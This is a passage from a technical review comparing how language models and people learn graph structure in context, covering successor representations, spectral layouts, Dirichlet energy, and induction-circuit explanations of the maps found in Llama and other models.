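A more basic difficulty for the percolation hypothesis is that each step of a walk starts where the last one ended, so the edges crossed always form one connected piece. A walk on the grid therefore never produces separate clusters of known edges that could merge. Random pairs can produce separate clusters, but the researchers used pairs for the ring, where two missing edges are enough to cut the graph in two. A large ring therefore does not percolate until almost every edge is present. The hypothesis could still hold if an edge affects the model only after appearing several times. The effective edges could then be scattered over the graph even during a walk, but nobody has shown this.

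### Shuffled days of the week

The model has learned no strong structure among random words that would conflict with the graph. To introduce such a conflict, Park and colleagues used the seven days of the week, which already lie on a circle in the model's representations because of its training. They shuffled the days into a new ring in which no day was next to its usual neighbours, and gave the model random pairs from that ring.

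In layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the days of the week as a circle in their usual order, and the links of the new ring crossed that circle like the lines of a star. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components. The energy measured on the new ring fell in those two components as the prompt grew, so the prompt was evidently changing those directions in particular.

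The model's predictions changed more than the layout of its vectors did. At the start of the prompt, the model tended to predict days that are neighbours in the ordinary week. This tendency weakened quickly at first and then slowly. The model came to predict mainly according to the new ring, even though the ordinary order still accounted for more of the spread among its vectors than the new one did.

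Principal components are ordered by how much the representations vary along them, which need not match how much they matter for the task. Someone who looked only at the usual plot of the first two components would have concluded that the model had not learned the new ring. In a milder example, the ring of random words appeared in the second and third components of Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model that Park and colleagues tested.

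None of the main human experiments used a graph that conflicted with an order people had known for years. The closest parallel is the virtual-arena study by Garvert, Saanum and colleagues, but the objects' positions and the order in which participants encountered them were both new, and they did not conflict the way two orders of the days of the week do.

### A graph from the human experiments

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 70B, an 80-layer language model, on the community graph that Schapiro and colleagues had used with people. The model read a question asking for the next object in the sequence, followed by 401 words from a random walk, separated by commas. The words were names of everyday objects taken from a database, and the researchers repeated the procedure 20 times with new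 names.

Demircan and colleagues almost certainly used the original graph, although their main text loosely describes three communities of "five fully connected nodes". Full connection would join the two border nodes of each community, giving them five neighbours instead of four. The appendix states that every node had four neighbours, and the results agree. With four equally likely next words, nobody can predict the right one more than 25 percent of the time in the long run. In the fully connected version the limit would be 22.7 percent, and the model reached 24.3 percent.

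The model came close to the 25 percent ceiling after about 100 transitions, whereas Kahn and colleagues gave people 1,500 trials on a graph of this kind. But this speed is weak evidence that the model learned the communities, since a model can reach the ceiling by knowing one valid successor of each word.

Demircan and colleagues recorded the vector at the comma after each word. The comma is always the same token, so differences between these vectors must come from the preceding text. For each layer, they measured the distances between the vectors from the last visit to each of the 15 nodes, then used multidimensional scaling to draw a map. Over successive layers, the map increasingly resembled one drawn from the successor representation, with the three communities separated.

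They also tested whether the vectors distinguish border nodes, which they call bottlenecks, from other nodes. They trained a linear classifier on all but one run and tested it on the remaining run. Since the names changed from run to run, the classifier could not rely on particular words. It worked from about layer 20 onwards and was most accurate around the middle of the model. Predicting the next word doesn't require this information, because border nodes have four equally likely successors, as all other nodes do. The evidence for such a code is more direct in the language model than in people, because Mark and colleagues had only indirect evidence when they suggested a similar one in the human entorhinal cortex.

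To compare the model's representations more precisely with the successor representation, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each of the model's vectors from a limited number of active features. These features are often easier to interpret than the original coordinates. The features that best matched the successor representation correlated with it at 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the best matches to the transition matrix. Picking the best matches from thousands of features inflates both correlations, but a second method that compares whole sets of vectors gave the same ranking.

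Temporal difference learning is one way to learn a successor representation. After each step, it corrects a long-range prediction by comparing it with the prediction from the next state, and the gap between the two is called the temporal difference error. Demircan and colleagues found features that correlated with this error at 0.60, while the correlation for a signal of how surprising each transition was reached only 0.18. When they set the feature most like the error to zero in layer 64, accuracy fell from 24.3 to 18.9 percent and the communities became distorted in the next layer. So the feature, or something closely linked to it, matters for the task. In two other tasks, they also removed features unrelated to the error as a control, but they report no such control for the graph task.

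This is the most direct comparison between people and language models because the graph is the same, but the tests are less alike. Schapiro and colleagues analysed only Hamiltonian paths, to exclude the effects of recent repetition, whereas the language model's vectors come from the random walk. A random walk tends to stay in one community for a while, so the last visits to the members of a community tend to fall close together and follow much the same words. Any trace of recent text in the vectors would then make the vectors for members of the same community more similar.

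A fading trace of past words would also resemble the successor representation. On this graph, a random walk is as likely to have been at a given node a few steps ago as it is to be there the same number of steps later. The trace therefore has the same average form as a discounted forecast of future words. Giving the model a Hamiltonian path after the random walk, as Schapiro and colleagues did with people, would help separate what it has learned about the graph from what it has just read, but this experiment did not include one.

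The community graph is also an easy case because members of a community share most of their possible next words. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the comma, so the communities would emerge even if these vectors encoded only next-word probabilities. The square grid is a harder test because two neighbours on it never have a neighbour in common. Vectors that encoded only next-word probabilities would not place grid neighbours close together, but Park and colleagues found layouts that do.

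### Other models

Park and colleagues found similar layouts and energy curves in two more Llama models and in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, gave a larger, 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model walks of up to 1,024 tokens on a 6×6 grid. They tested it on five-word walks containing no four-word stretch that it had seen before. Early in the prompt, the model scored neighbours and other words about equally as the next word, but late in the prompt it scored neighbours much higher. Including the test walk once near the start of the prompt made almost no difference, so the model wasn't just repeating a remembered passage, although it may have relied on individual transitions.

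Hosseini and colleagues measured how sharply the path traced by the vectors turns at each word. In the middle layers, the path became straighter as the prompt grew, as it would if the vectors came to form a grid-like layout. At an inner node of a flat square grid, a random walk goes straight on, turns left, turns right or doubles back with equal probability, so its average turn is 90 degrees. If the words instead had unrelated vectors of equal length, the path would turn 120 degrees when the walk moved to a new word and 180 degrees when it doubled back, for an average of 135. Other changes could also straighten the path, and the researchers found the same straightening in ordinary prose, so the result supports a grid layout but does not establish it.

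*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* reports the broadest replication, using three sizes of Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The graphs were square grids and straight lines of 16 or 25 words, and as with the ring, the prompts for the lines were random pairs. The researchers divided the Dirichlet energy by the total squared distance between all pairs of words, so that shrinking all the vectors together can't lower it. They also correlated distances between the vectors with distances in the graph. In general, the energy fell and the correlation rose as the prompts grew longer.

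The length at which the layout fitted best, as measured by that correlation in two late layers, varied widely:

| Model | 16-word line | 25-word line | 4×4 grid | 5×5 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | 1,200 | 1,350 | 350 | 650 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 450 | 500 | 850 | 1,550 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 1,300 | 1,500 | 300 | 100 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 150 | 200 | 100 | 800 |

Most models needed more text for the larger version of a graph, which is consistent with the power law for accuracy, but the smallest Gemma model peaked on the 5×5 grid after only 100 tokens. Its layout for that grid was also less orderly than most. When a curve is nearly flat at the top, chance can move its highest point a long way, so the individual entries are not very reliable.

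However, a layout can get worse as the prompt gets longer. On the 16-word line, OLMo's layout formed quickly and then fell apart much later in the prompt. These figures are for prompts that placed the sequence in the model's own reply. When the same kind of sequence appeared in the user's message, OLMo's layout for this line was best at a length of 1,400 instead of 150. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* does not explain the collapse. The layout also weakened in the patients whom Tacikowski and colleagues recorded, but only after the walks had ended, whereas OLMo was still reading valid pairs when its layout fell apart.

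## Whether the geometry is spectral or only places neighbours together

In most of the layouts described so far, neighbours lie closer together than other pairs. That satisfies the weak version of the geometry test but not the strong one, because several different codes would bring neighbours together. A map-like signal could follow any of these four quantities:

- Shortest-path distance is the smallest number of links between two items.
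- Direct transition strength is the probability, in the matrix T, that one item comes straight after the other. It is zero for all pairs without a link, however near each other they are.
- A discounted sum over paths counts every route between two items, with less weight for longer routes.
- Spectral coordinates give each item a position, read off the smoothest eigenvectors of the Laplacian, and two items are as far apart as their positions.

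Researchers use three versions of the discounted sum. One is communicability, e^A = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, where each entry of Aⁿ is the number of n-step routes between two nodes. Another is the successor representation, (I − γT)⁻¹ = I + γT + γ²T² + ….

The third version comes from Lynn, Kahn and colleagues' *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory*. To register a transition, a person who sees a new item has to recall the item before it. The model assumes that the person sometimes recalls an item from n steps further back instead, with probability (1 − h)hⁿ. Over a long walk, the person's estimate of the transition probabilities then approaches (1 − h)T(I − hT)⁻¹. With h = 0 the estimate is exactly T, and as h approaches 1 it no longer reflects the graph. When Lynn and colleagues fitted this model to 358 sequences of key presses, 40 fitted best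 with no errors and 73 with no knowledge of the graph. The other 245 had an average error rate equivalent to h = 0.74.

With γ = h, subtracting the identity matrix from the successor representation and multiplying the result by (1 − h)/h gives this estimate. So apart from a constant factor, the two differ only in how they relate each item to itself. *Humans parsimoniously represent auditory sequences by pruning and completing the underlying network structure* (Benjamin, Fló and colleagues, 2023) also treats them as the same model up to a constant.

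### The same eigenvectors

On a regular graph, where every node has d neighbours, the memory-error estimate and communicability have the same eigenvectors as L, T and the successor representation, because they are also weighted sums of powers of T (A = dT). An eigenvector with Laplacian eigenvalue λ has eigenvalue μ = 1 − λ/d under T. Its eigenvalue is 1/(1 − γμ) for the successor representation, (1 − h)μ/(1 − hμ) for the memory-error estimate, and e^(dμ) for communicability. All three increase with μ, so they rank the eigenvectors in the same order, from smoothest to roughest.

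For the six-word ring, the eigenvalues are:

| Pattern on the ring | L | T | Successor representation, γ = 0.9 | Communicability | Memory-error estimate, h = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 10 | 7.39 | 1 |
| Circle (two eigenvectors) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| Triangle (two eigenvectors) | 3 | −0.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| Alternating signs | 4 | −1 | 0.53 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

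Suppose a learner represents each word by its row of the successor representation, which lists the expected visits to all six words. PCA then shows a perfect circle that accounts for 84 percent of the variance. But the squared distances between words one, two and three links apart have the ratio 1 to 2.1 to 2.6, whereas in spectral coordinates the ratio would be 1 to 3 to 4.

Shortest-path distances, whose squares are in the proportion 1 to 4 to 9, produce the same circle, because on a ring any measure that depends only on how many links separate two words has these sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors. A ring-shaped plot is therefore not enough to identify which quantity the learner's code follows. We need either the proportions of the distances or a graph on which different pairs are close under each candidate measure.

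### Neighbours in different communities

The 15-node community graph is such a graph, because the two border nodes of each community have links to other communities but not to each other. In the two smoothest eigenvectors, the three inner nodes of a community share a single point. If that point is at distance 1 from the centre of the layout, the candidates compare as follows:

| Pair | Links | Transition probability | Memory-error estimate, h = 0.74 | Expected visits, γ = 0.9 | Spectral distance |
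|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border node and inner node, same community | 1 | 0.25 | 0.163 | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| Two border nodes, same community | 2 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Linked border nodes, different communities | 1 | 0.25 | 0.106 | 0.74 | 1.14 |

Shortest paths and transition probabilities are the same for the first and last rows. In the spectral layout, the link between communities is almost four times as long as a link from a border node to an inner node, and longer than the gap between two border nodes that never follow each other. In the last two rows, the discounted sum is higher for the linked pair than for the unlinked pair when the discount is below 0.8, and lower when it is above 0.8.

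Human reaction times count against the first two candidates, because neither link counts nor single-step probabilities explain why people respond more slowly at crossings. *Network architectures supporting learnability*, a review, describes this slowing as a recurring result. Lynn and colleagues also found it among 120 people on Hamiltonian walks (p = 0.010), where Kahn and colleagues' smaller sample had left it uncertain. However, on those walks a model with only single-step probabilities described the responses better than the memory-error model did, once Lynn and colleagues accounted for its having fewer parameters.

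A second experiment tests whether people learn only the strength of direct transitions. Lynn and colleagues arranged 15 key combinations in a ring, linked each to the two nearest on either side, and inserted 50 forbidden transitions, between unlinked combinations, into a walk of 1,500 steps. The 78 participants responded 28 milliseconds more slowly when a forbidden transition led three or four links away than when it led two links away (p = 0.011). All these transitions had probability zero in the graph, so participants must have learned something about longer distances.

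Benjamin and colleagues made the key comparison between unlinked pairs within a community and linked pairs across communities. They played streams of tones or syllables, four per second, to 727 adults online. The streams followed walks on graphs with two communities of six sounds. Two versions of the graph had one or two links per node removed. After about four minutes of listening, participants heard two short sequences at a time and chose the one that better matched the stream.

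With one link removed per node, participants found unheard transitions within a community more familiar than heard transitions between communities. With two links removed, this difference was only marginal (p = 0.046 before correction for multiple tests). Spectral coordinates predict this preference for unheard transitions, but so does a discounted sum with a long enough reach.

Benjamin and colleagues used a memory-error model with a value equivalent to h = 0.94. It correlated with the choices at about 0.8, close to the ceiling of 0.84 set by noise in the data. Hitting time, the average number of steps a walk takes to get from one node to another, did equally well, and communicability did worse. They did not test spectral coordinates as a separate model, but hitting time is nearly such a model. The hitting times in both directions between two nodes add up to a constant times their squared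 distance in a layout that uses all the non-constant Laplacian eigenvectors, each divided by the square root of its eigenvalue. The good fit of hitting time therefore gives no reason to prefer a discounted sum to a spectral code that uses all these eigenvectors.

Recordings of brain activity provide less evidence about the crucial pairs, because the published comparisons average them with many others. In the 15-node graph, two pictures from the same community are 1.1 links apart on average, and two from different communities are 3.0 links apart. A brain that represented only the number of links between pictures would therefore also have more similar patterns within communities. Only the three linked pairs across communities and the three unlinked pairs of border nodes within communities could rule out such a representation, and they make up 6 of the 105 pairs.

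The averages also vary. In *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries*, scalp recordings correlated at 0.35 for pairs within a community and 0.29 for pairs across a learned boundary (p = 0.02). *Incidental learning of predictive temporal context within cortical representations of visual shape* found effects in only 27 of 758 brain parcels, and their direction differed by region. Members of a community were closer together in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex but further apart in parts of the frontal cortex and elsewhere. None of the four candidates predicts the second pattern.

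### The measures that brain researchers compared

Garvert and colleagues tested link distance, elapsed time, path lengths in one or both directions, distances in a drawing of the graph, communicability and the successor representation. They did not test Laplacian eigenvectors.

In the entorhinal cortex and subiculum, communicability predicted the signal with p-values of 0.001 on the left and 0.0005 on the right. The corresponding values were 0.005 and 0.007 for the successor representation, and 0.014 and 0.006 for link distance. These p-values come from separate regressions, so they don't establish that one measure predicts the signal better than another. The reaction times of the second group are better evidence, because one regression included communicability, link distance and distance in the drawing, and only communicability predicted the responses.

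Garvert and colleagues conclude that the map is not Euclidean, because communicability still predicted the signal on the left after they controlled for Euclidean distance. But they took their Euclidean distances from one particular drawing of the graph, in which all links had the same length. Spectral coordinates also place the nodes in a Euclidean space, at different positions. Communicability fits into such a space too, because e^A is the square of e^(A/2), so each entry of e^A is the inner product of two rows of e^(A/2). The result is therefore evidence against that drawing, but it does not rule out other Euclidean layouts, including spectral ones.

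Their graph is not regular, so the candidates have different eigenvectors there, and a suitable analysis could in principle separate them. Their version of the successor representation complicates this because it uses A in place of T. It therefore sums route counts, which need not match expected visits on an irregular graph. They also give the discount as 0.85 times the largest eigenvalue of A. They presumably mean 0.85 divided by that eigenvalue, since the sum converges only when the discount is below 1 divided by it.

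The ratios between distances in these data can't show whether the geometry is spectral or only places neighbours together, because the adaptation signal has no natural zero. Before drawing their map, Garvert and colleagues subtracted the smallest value from all the others and added 1. Adding a different constant would have changed the ratios, so only the order of the distances is meaningful.

The single-cell recordings allow a small test of whether the neural code reflects more than the number of links between nodes. On the triangular graph, each corner is two links away from the other two corners and from the inner node on the opposite side. Tacikowski and colleagues compared the probabilities that their decoder gave to each node when a patient saw a corner picture. After the walks, the probabilities for the corner's neighbours differed reliably from those for the other corners, but not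 from that for the opposite inner node. A code based on link counts would not produce this pattern.

The successor representation fits this result because walks visit the inner nodes close together in time. The spectral layout also fits it. In that layout, the distances from a corner to its neighbours, to the opposite inner node and to the other corners are in the ratio 1 to 1.47 to 1.95. In the ordinary drawing of the triangle, which Tacikowski and colleagues also used as a template, the ratio is 1 to 1.73 to 2. All three put the opposite inner node closer to the corner than the other corners are, so this comparison is not evidence for one over the others.

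### From low energy to principal components

For language models, Park and colleagues give a theorem that links falling Dirichlet energy to spectral coordinates. If the words' vectors are the rows of a matrix H, the singular value decomposition splits H into orthogonal patterns over the words, u₁, u₂ and so on, with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The total energy is the sum over k of σₖ² times the energy of uₖ.

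To rule out a layout with all the words at one point, Park and colleagues require each strength to stay at or above its own floor, with ε₁ > ε₂ > … > εₛ > 0. Minimising the energy lowers each strength to its floor and matches the strongest pattern with the smoothest eigenvector, the next strongest with the next smoothest, and so on. The smoothest eigenvector is constant, so PCA removes it, and the first two principal components are the spectral coordinates.

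The theorem's result depends heavily on the floors, since a pattern could vanish if its floor were zero, and two patterns could mix if their floors were equal. The theorem assumes that something keeps the words apart by the right amounts, but there is no explanation of what that would be in a language model. Its converse is false, because the slightly overlapping vectors on the six-word ring have exactly the right principal components even though their energy is far above the minimum.

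Park and colleagues measured how close Llama comes by computing the cosine between each of the first two components and the corresponding spectral coordinate. A cosine of 1 means that the two patterns match perfectly, and the squared cosine is the share of one pattern that lies along the other.

| Graph | First component | Second component | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.90, 0.91 |
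| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.89, 0.86 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.56, 0.57 |

Two unrelated patterns over 16 words would typically have a cosine of about 0.2, so the match for the grid is very unlikely to be accidental. The hexagonal lattice matches much less well. The cosines in the table may understate the agreement, because the second and third eigenvalues are equal on the ring and the square grid. Any rotation of the two spectral axes is then equally valid, and the cosines depend on the rotation chosen. A rotation of 41 degrees would lower both cosines to 0.755 even if the two planes were identical. The values in each row of the table are nearly equal, as they would be after such a rotation. Comparing the planes instead of the axes would remove this ambiguity.

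The cosines also leave out how much of the spread the two components account for, which is what distinguishes a spectral layout from a code that only places neighbours together. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) comes closer to measuring this. Yang and colleagues rescaled Llama's vectors to the same overall size at each layer and divided their energy among the eigenvectors. The total energy fell from layer to layer, while the energy in the two smoothest non-constant patterns rose. The spread therefore shifts towards the smooth patterns, which is good evidence that the layout becomes more spectral with depth.

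Yang and colleagues compute their eigenvectors from a reweighted graph that gives more weight to links between nodes the walk visits often. In their plots, this graph reproduces the compressed edges of Llama's grid better than the original graph does. They also prove, for a simplified transformer with assumed attention patterns, that the smooth patterns come to dominate. On this account, the falling energy is a by-product, and they point out that a model that was minimizing energy could easily have reached zero.

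On the community graph, Llama's vectors must hold information that the two-dimensional spectral layout lacks. Demircan and colleagues could tell border nodes from inner nodes with a linear classifier, but in the plane of the two smooth eigenvectors, both kinds of node surround the centre, so no straight line separates them. The eigenvector that does separate them, with 1 at every inner node and −1.5 at every border node, is rough, with an eigenvalue of 5 compared with 0.43 for the smooth pair. The extra information may come from a signal separate from the map.

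The better fit of the successor representation in that study may show only that Llama gives the smooth patterns more weight than single-step probabilities would. On this graph, the successor representation and the transition matrix have the same eigenvectors and differ only in how they weight them. If each node's vector is its row of the matrix, the smooth pair of eigenvectors accounts for 58 percent of the spread with the transition matrix and 85 percent with the successor representation at γ = 0.9. Demircan and colleagues did not test a purely spectral code, in which the smooth pair would account for all of the spread.

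### Why similar maps need not have similar causes

The methods used to draw these maps are biased towards smooth layouts. Classical multidimensional scaling squares the distances, subtracts the row and column averages, multiplies by −1/2 and plots the leading eigenvectors of the result. PCA centres the data and plots the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of inner products. If similarity declines smoothly along a regular graph, both methods tend to return smooth Laplacian eigenvectors, whatever produced the similarity. Demircan and colleagues used the classical method. Garvert and colleagues used a variant that moves the points until their distances fit the data, but it also finds the best layout in a plane and discards any structure that doesn't fit there.

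Finding the same map in a brain and a language model does not show that they work alike, because the eigenvector argument shows that a great many processes can produce that map. Correlations with a template have the same weakness. As the patients watched the walks, the recordings by Tacikowski and colleagues came to fit all three templates better, because the templates resemble one another.

The memory-error model and the successor representation are an extreme case. Their matrices differ only on the diagonal and by a constant, although the first describes a learner who misremembers what came before and the second a learner who predicts what will come later. To test for memory errors directly, Lynn and colleagues asked people whether each letter in a sequence matched the one shown one, two or three letters earlier. When people said yes, the letter had often last appeared near the target position,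 and the frequency fell exponentially with distance from it. The rate of decline, 0.32 per step, was close to the 0.30 estimated from reaction times. Across individuals, though, the two estimates correlated at only 0.28 (p = 0.047), so the memory test supports the error account but doesn't rule out prediction.

A learner could predict the next item perfectly without any map, by storing every transition in a lookup table and giving each item a vector unrelated to all the others. Similar maps are therefore evidence that neither people nor language models learn only in this way.

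In language models, researchers can change the layout directly, which can provide evidence that maps alone can't. Park and colleagues replaced the first two principal components of the current word's vector with those of another word. On the square grid, this raised the probability that Llama gave to the other word's neighbours from 0.16 to 0.55, and replacing a third component as well raised it to 0.65. Llama's predictions therefore depend on the plane shown in the plots and on at least one direction outside it.

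## What produces the layout inside the language model

A language model could do well at graph tracing by forming a map of the words and using it. Or it could look up which words followed the current one earlier in the prompt, and the map could be a side effect of that lookup. Park and colleagues argue that the model reorganizes its representations and that the new layout allows it to predict valid words. Other researchers have since argued for the lookup, or for a mixture of the two.

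### Copying earlier transitions

When a walk returns to apple, any word that followed apple before is a valid prediction, because consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours. A model can therefore predict the next word by recalling one that followed apple earlier, which Park and colleagues call the memorization solution. To test it, they calculated how accuracy would rise for a learner that scores 1 at every word it has seen before and 0 at every new one. If each of n words is equally likely at each position, the current word has appeared among the previous l words with probability 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ. They also derived a curve that rises more slowly, for a learner that must have seen the word twice.

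With a set of 16 words, these curves reach 0.9 after 36 and 61 words, whereas Llama needs about 1,000 tokens to reach 0.9 on the 4×4 grid. Park and colleagues found a similar mismatch on a 50-word ring, a 25-word grid and several hexagonal lattices. They concluded that the model was probably doing something more interesting than copying.

This comparison only rules out copying with perfect recall. A real copying mechanism competes with what the model has learned from ordinary text, and it may need many examples of a transition before it outweighs that learning. Learning more slowly than a perfect copier also doesn't suggest that the model has grasped the graph, because a learner that knew every link works in both directions could always predict a step back to the previous word and would score 1 from the second word on. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*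 recomputes the two curves from actual walks and uses them only to show when copying becomes possible.

Transformers have a mechanism for this kind of copying, the induction circuit, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked to in-context learning. The circuit consists of attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. When sand follows apple, a previous-token head copies information about apple into the vector at sand, which labels that vector as "came after apple". When apple appears again, an induction head attends to the vector with that label and makes sand a more likely prediction. If water has also followed apple, the head attends to both vectors and divides the probability between sand and water.

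*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces such a circuit in a small transformer. The circuit gives each possible next state a probability roughly equal to the fraction of times that state has followed the current one so far. On a random walk, this means estimating one row of the transition matrix T from the prompt, which requires no information about any word more than one step away.

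*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* tests whether Llama depends on this circuit. Arditi first gave the model the same 32 random tokens twice in a row and scored each of its 1,024 heads on how much it attends to the preceding token and how much it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. Arditi then set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero while the model traced the 4×4 grid.

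| Heads removed | Accuracy late in the prompt | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not shown |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | Not shown |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not shown |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Gone |

Without its top 32 induction heads, the model still has the grid but predicts badly, so the layout alone does not produce good predictions. This fits the finding in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that models often cannot use such representations for other purposes. The layout could still contribute, though. Removing the previous-token heads destroys both the grid and the copying, so we can't tell which loss caused the drop to 0.30.

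According to Arditi's conference abstract, induction circuits can fully explain performance on the task, but these results do not establish that. Without the top 32 induction heads, accuracy is still twice the chance level of 0.20 and keeps rising as the prompt grows. Weaker induction heads may account for this, but so might another process.

Repeating a test walk has a small effect, a tenth of a standard deviation, which Hosseini and colleagues take as evidence that the model uses a learned representation of the graph instead of only copying. However, a walk of 1,024 words on their 6×6 grid already crosses each edge about 8.5 times in each direction. One more crossing makes little difference to an induction circuit, which copies single transitions, so such a circuit would also show a small effect.

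Another of their experiments is harder to explain by literal copying, because a circuit that matches only identical words could not produce the result. The walk ran over a hidden 4×4 grid in which each node stood for four words of similar meaning, and at each visit the prompt showed one of the four at random. The researchers withheld all transitions between certain words at neighbouring nodes. The model still scored the withheld words well above words from non-neighbouring nodes, though below words it had seen in that position.

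A circuit that also matches similar words could use what followed one animal to predict what follows another. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) examine more broadly how far the induction mechanism can handle this kind of layered structure in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*. A cleaner test of the map would withhold a single edge from an ordinary grid of unrelated words. Copying forward or in reverse could not supply the missing transition, but a map built from the other 23 edges would still place the two words close together.

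### How mixing neighbours draws a ring

If the model predicts by copying, the layout still needs an explanation. Arditi proposes that it comes from the labels. A previous-token head adds something of the preceding word to the current word's vector, and on a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, each word's vector then contains equal amounts of all its neighbours:

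new vector of word i = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) × (sum of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i)

Here eᵢ is the word's original vector and |N(i)| is its number of neighbours. Arditi applied this formula once to 16 random vectors with 4,096 coordinates each. PCA showed no structure before this step and a clear 4×4 grid after it.

The six-word ring shows why one step of mixing is enough. Long random vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so suppose that the six original vectors are exactly perpendicular and have length 1. Mixing adds half of each neighbor's vector to a word's own, so apple becomes apple + ½ sand + ½ water, and sand becomes sand + ½ apple + ½ math. The inner product of these two new vectors is 1. It is ¼ for apple and math, which are two links apart and both contain half of sand, and 0 for apple and bird, which are on opposite sides of the ring. The squared distance between every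 pair was 2 before mixing. It is now 1, 2.5 and 3 for words one, two and three links apart, compared with a ratio of 1 to 3 to 4 on a perfect circle.

In matrix form, the step multiplies the vectors by I + T. This scales their component along an eigenvector of T with eigenvalue m by 1 + m, and the expected variance along that eigenvector is proportional to (1 + m)².

| Pattern on the ring | m | Variance after mixing | Share of centred variance |
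|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (two eigenvectors) | 0.5 | 2.25 each | 90 percent |
| Triangle (two eigenvectors) | −0.5 | 0.25 each | 10 percent |
| Alternating signs | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The constant pattern has a variance of 4, but PCA removes it by centring. The circle's share of the variance rises from 40 to 90 percent in a single step, and the energy divided by the total spread falls from 2.4 to 1.2, compared with 1 for a perfect circle. In the same calculation for the 4×4 grid, the first two components' share rises less, from 13 to about 37 percent, but they correctly represent the grid's two directions, one each.

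If mixing produces the layout, then even before any averaging, each vector at math should depend on whether plane or egg came before it. Arditi plotted the last 200 vectors of a 1,400-word walk and found that they form separate clusters for each pair of words. The cluster for plane followed by math lies between the averages for plane and math. We would have no reason to expect these clusters if the model gave each word one fixed position on a map.

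The toy model assumes that a head adds the preceding word's vector unchanged, but Arditi points out that real heads cannot do this. Each of Llama's heads can pass on only a small part of the 4,096-dimensional space, and it transforms what it passes on. If the heads moved the neighbour's contribution into directions unrelated to the words' own vectors, the variances on the ring would be proportional to 1 + m² instead of (1 + m)². The circle and the triangle would then be equally strong, the alternating pattern would be stronger than either, and PCA would show no ring. The clusters between word averages suggest that Llama's heads preserve enough of the neighbour's own direction to avoid this, but nobody has measured how much they preserve.

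The ring that Park and colleagues used is also a harder case, because its prompt listed random pairs of neighbours. If nothing separates the pairs, the first word of a pair usually follows an unrelated word. Only half of the mixing then involves neighbours, and the circle's share on the six-word ring falls from 90 to 69 percent.

Arditi also notes that the experiments cover only the 4×4 grid, where copying pairs is enough to solve the task, and that mixing does not explain why the grid appears late. For that, Arditi cites the work of Yang and colleagues as a possibly more complete account.

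### Repeated mixing across layers

Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to every layer. In their proof, all vectors for the same word in a given layer approach a common vector as the prompt gets longer, and at position k the gap is at most a constant divided by √k. These common vectors change from layer to layer by a fixed rule. Each word's new vector is a weighted sum of its own vector, the average of its neighbours' vectors, the average of all words' vectors and the vector of the first token in the prompt.

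The last two contributions are the same for every word, so they shift the whole layout without changing its shape. The others multiply each pattern by a + bm, where a is the weight on the word itself, b is the weight on its neighbours and m is the pattern's eigenvalue. Smooth patterns have the largest m, so each layer strengthens them relative to the rough ones. Yang and colleagues call this a low-frequency bias. On the six-word ring with equal weights, the circle accounts for 90 percent of the centred variance after one layer, as in Arditi's model, and 98.8 percent after two.

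Without a word's own contribution, each layer would replace the word's vector with the average of its neighbours' vectors. The factor would then be m, and the alternating pattern and the checkerboard pattern on a square grid, which both have m = −1, would never shrink. Transformers avoid this because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it.

Yang and colleagues' proof doesn't cover where the attention weights come from. They assume that attention to neighbours is spread over all their past appearances, in proportion to how often each neighbour has occurred. They also assume that the rest of each layer does not restore the rough patterns faster than attention removes them. A previous-token head does not meet the first assumption, since it puts nearly all its weight on one position. In Arditi's clusters, vectors for the same word have not merged after 1,400 words, so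 Llama is still some way from the limit that the theorem describes.

To check their assumptions, Yang and colleagues measured where Llama's attention goes. More than 72 percent goes to earlier appearances of the same word, to its neighbours or to the first token. But on a 4×4 grid, attention spread evenly over the prompt would put 28 percent on the same word and its neighbours. The 72 percent figure also includes the first token, which carries no information about the graph. Yang and colleagues treat that token as a place where heads put unused attention. The measurement doesn't test whether attention is spread in proportion to frequency, which the proof requires.

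Attention to all past neighbours could help explain why the grid appears late, because the model has few past neighbours to attend to early in the prompt. But the theorem only sets an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't predict how many words Llama should need.

Yang and colleagues attribute the compressed edges of Llama's grid to the same attention to past neighbours. The walk visits inner words more often, so they receive more of it. In Yang and colleagues' reweighted graph, the strength of each link is the product of how often the walk visits the two words it connects.

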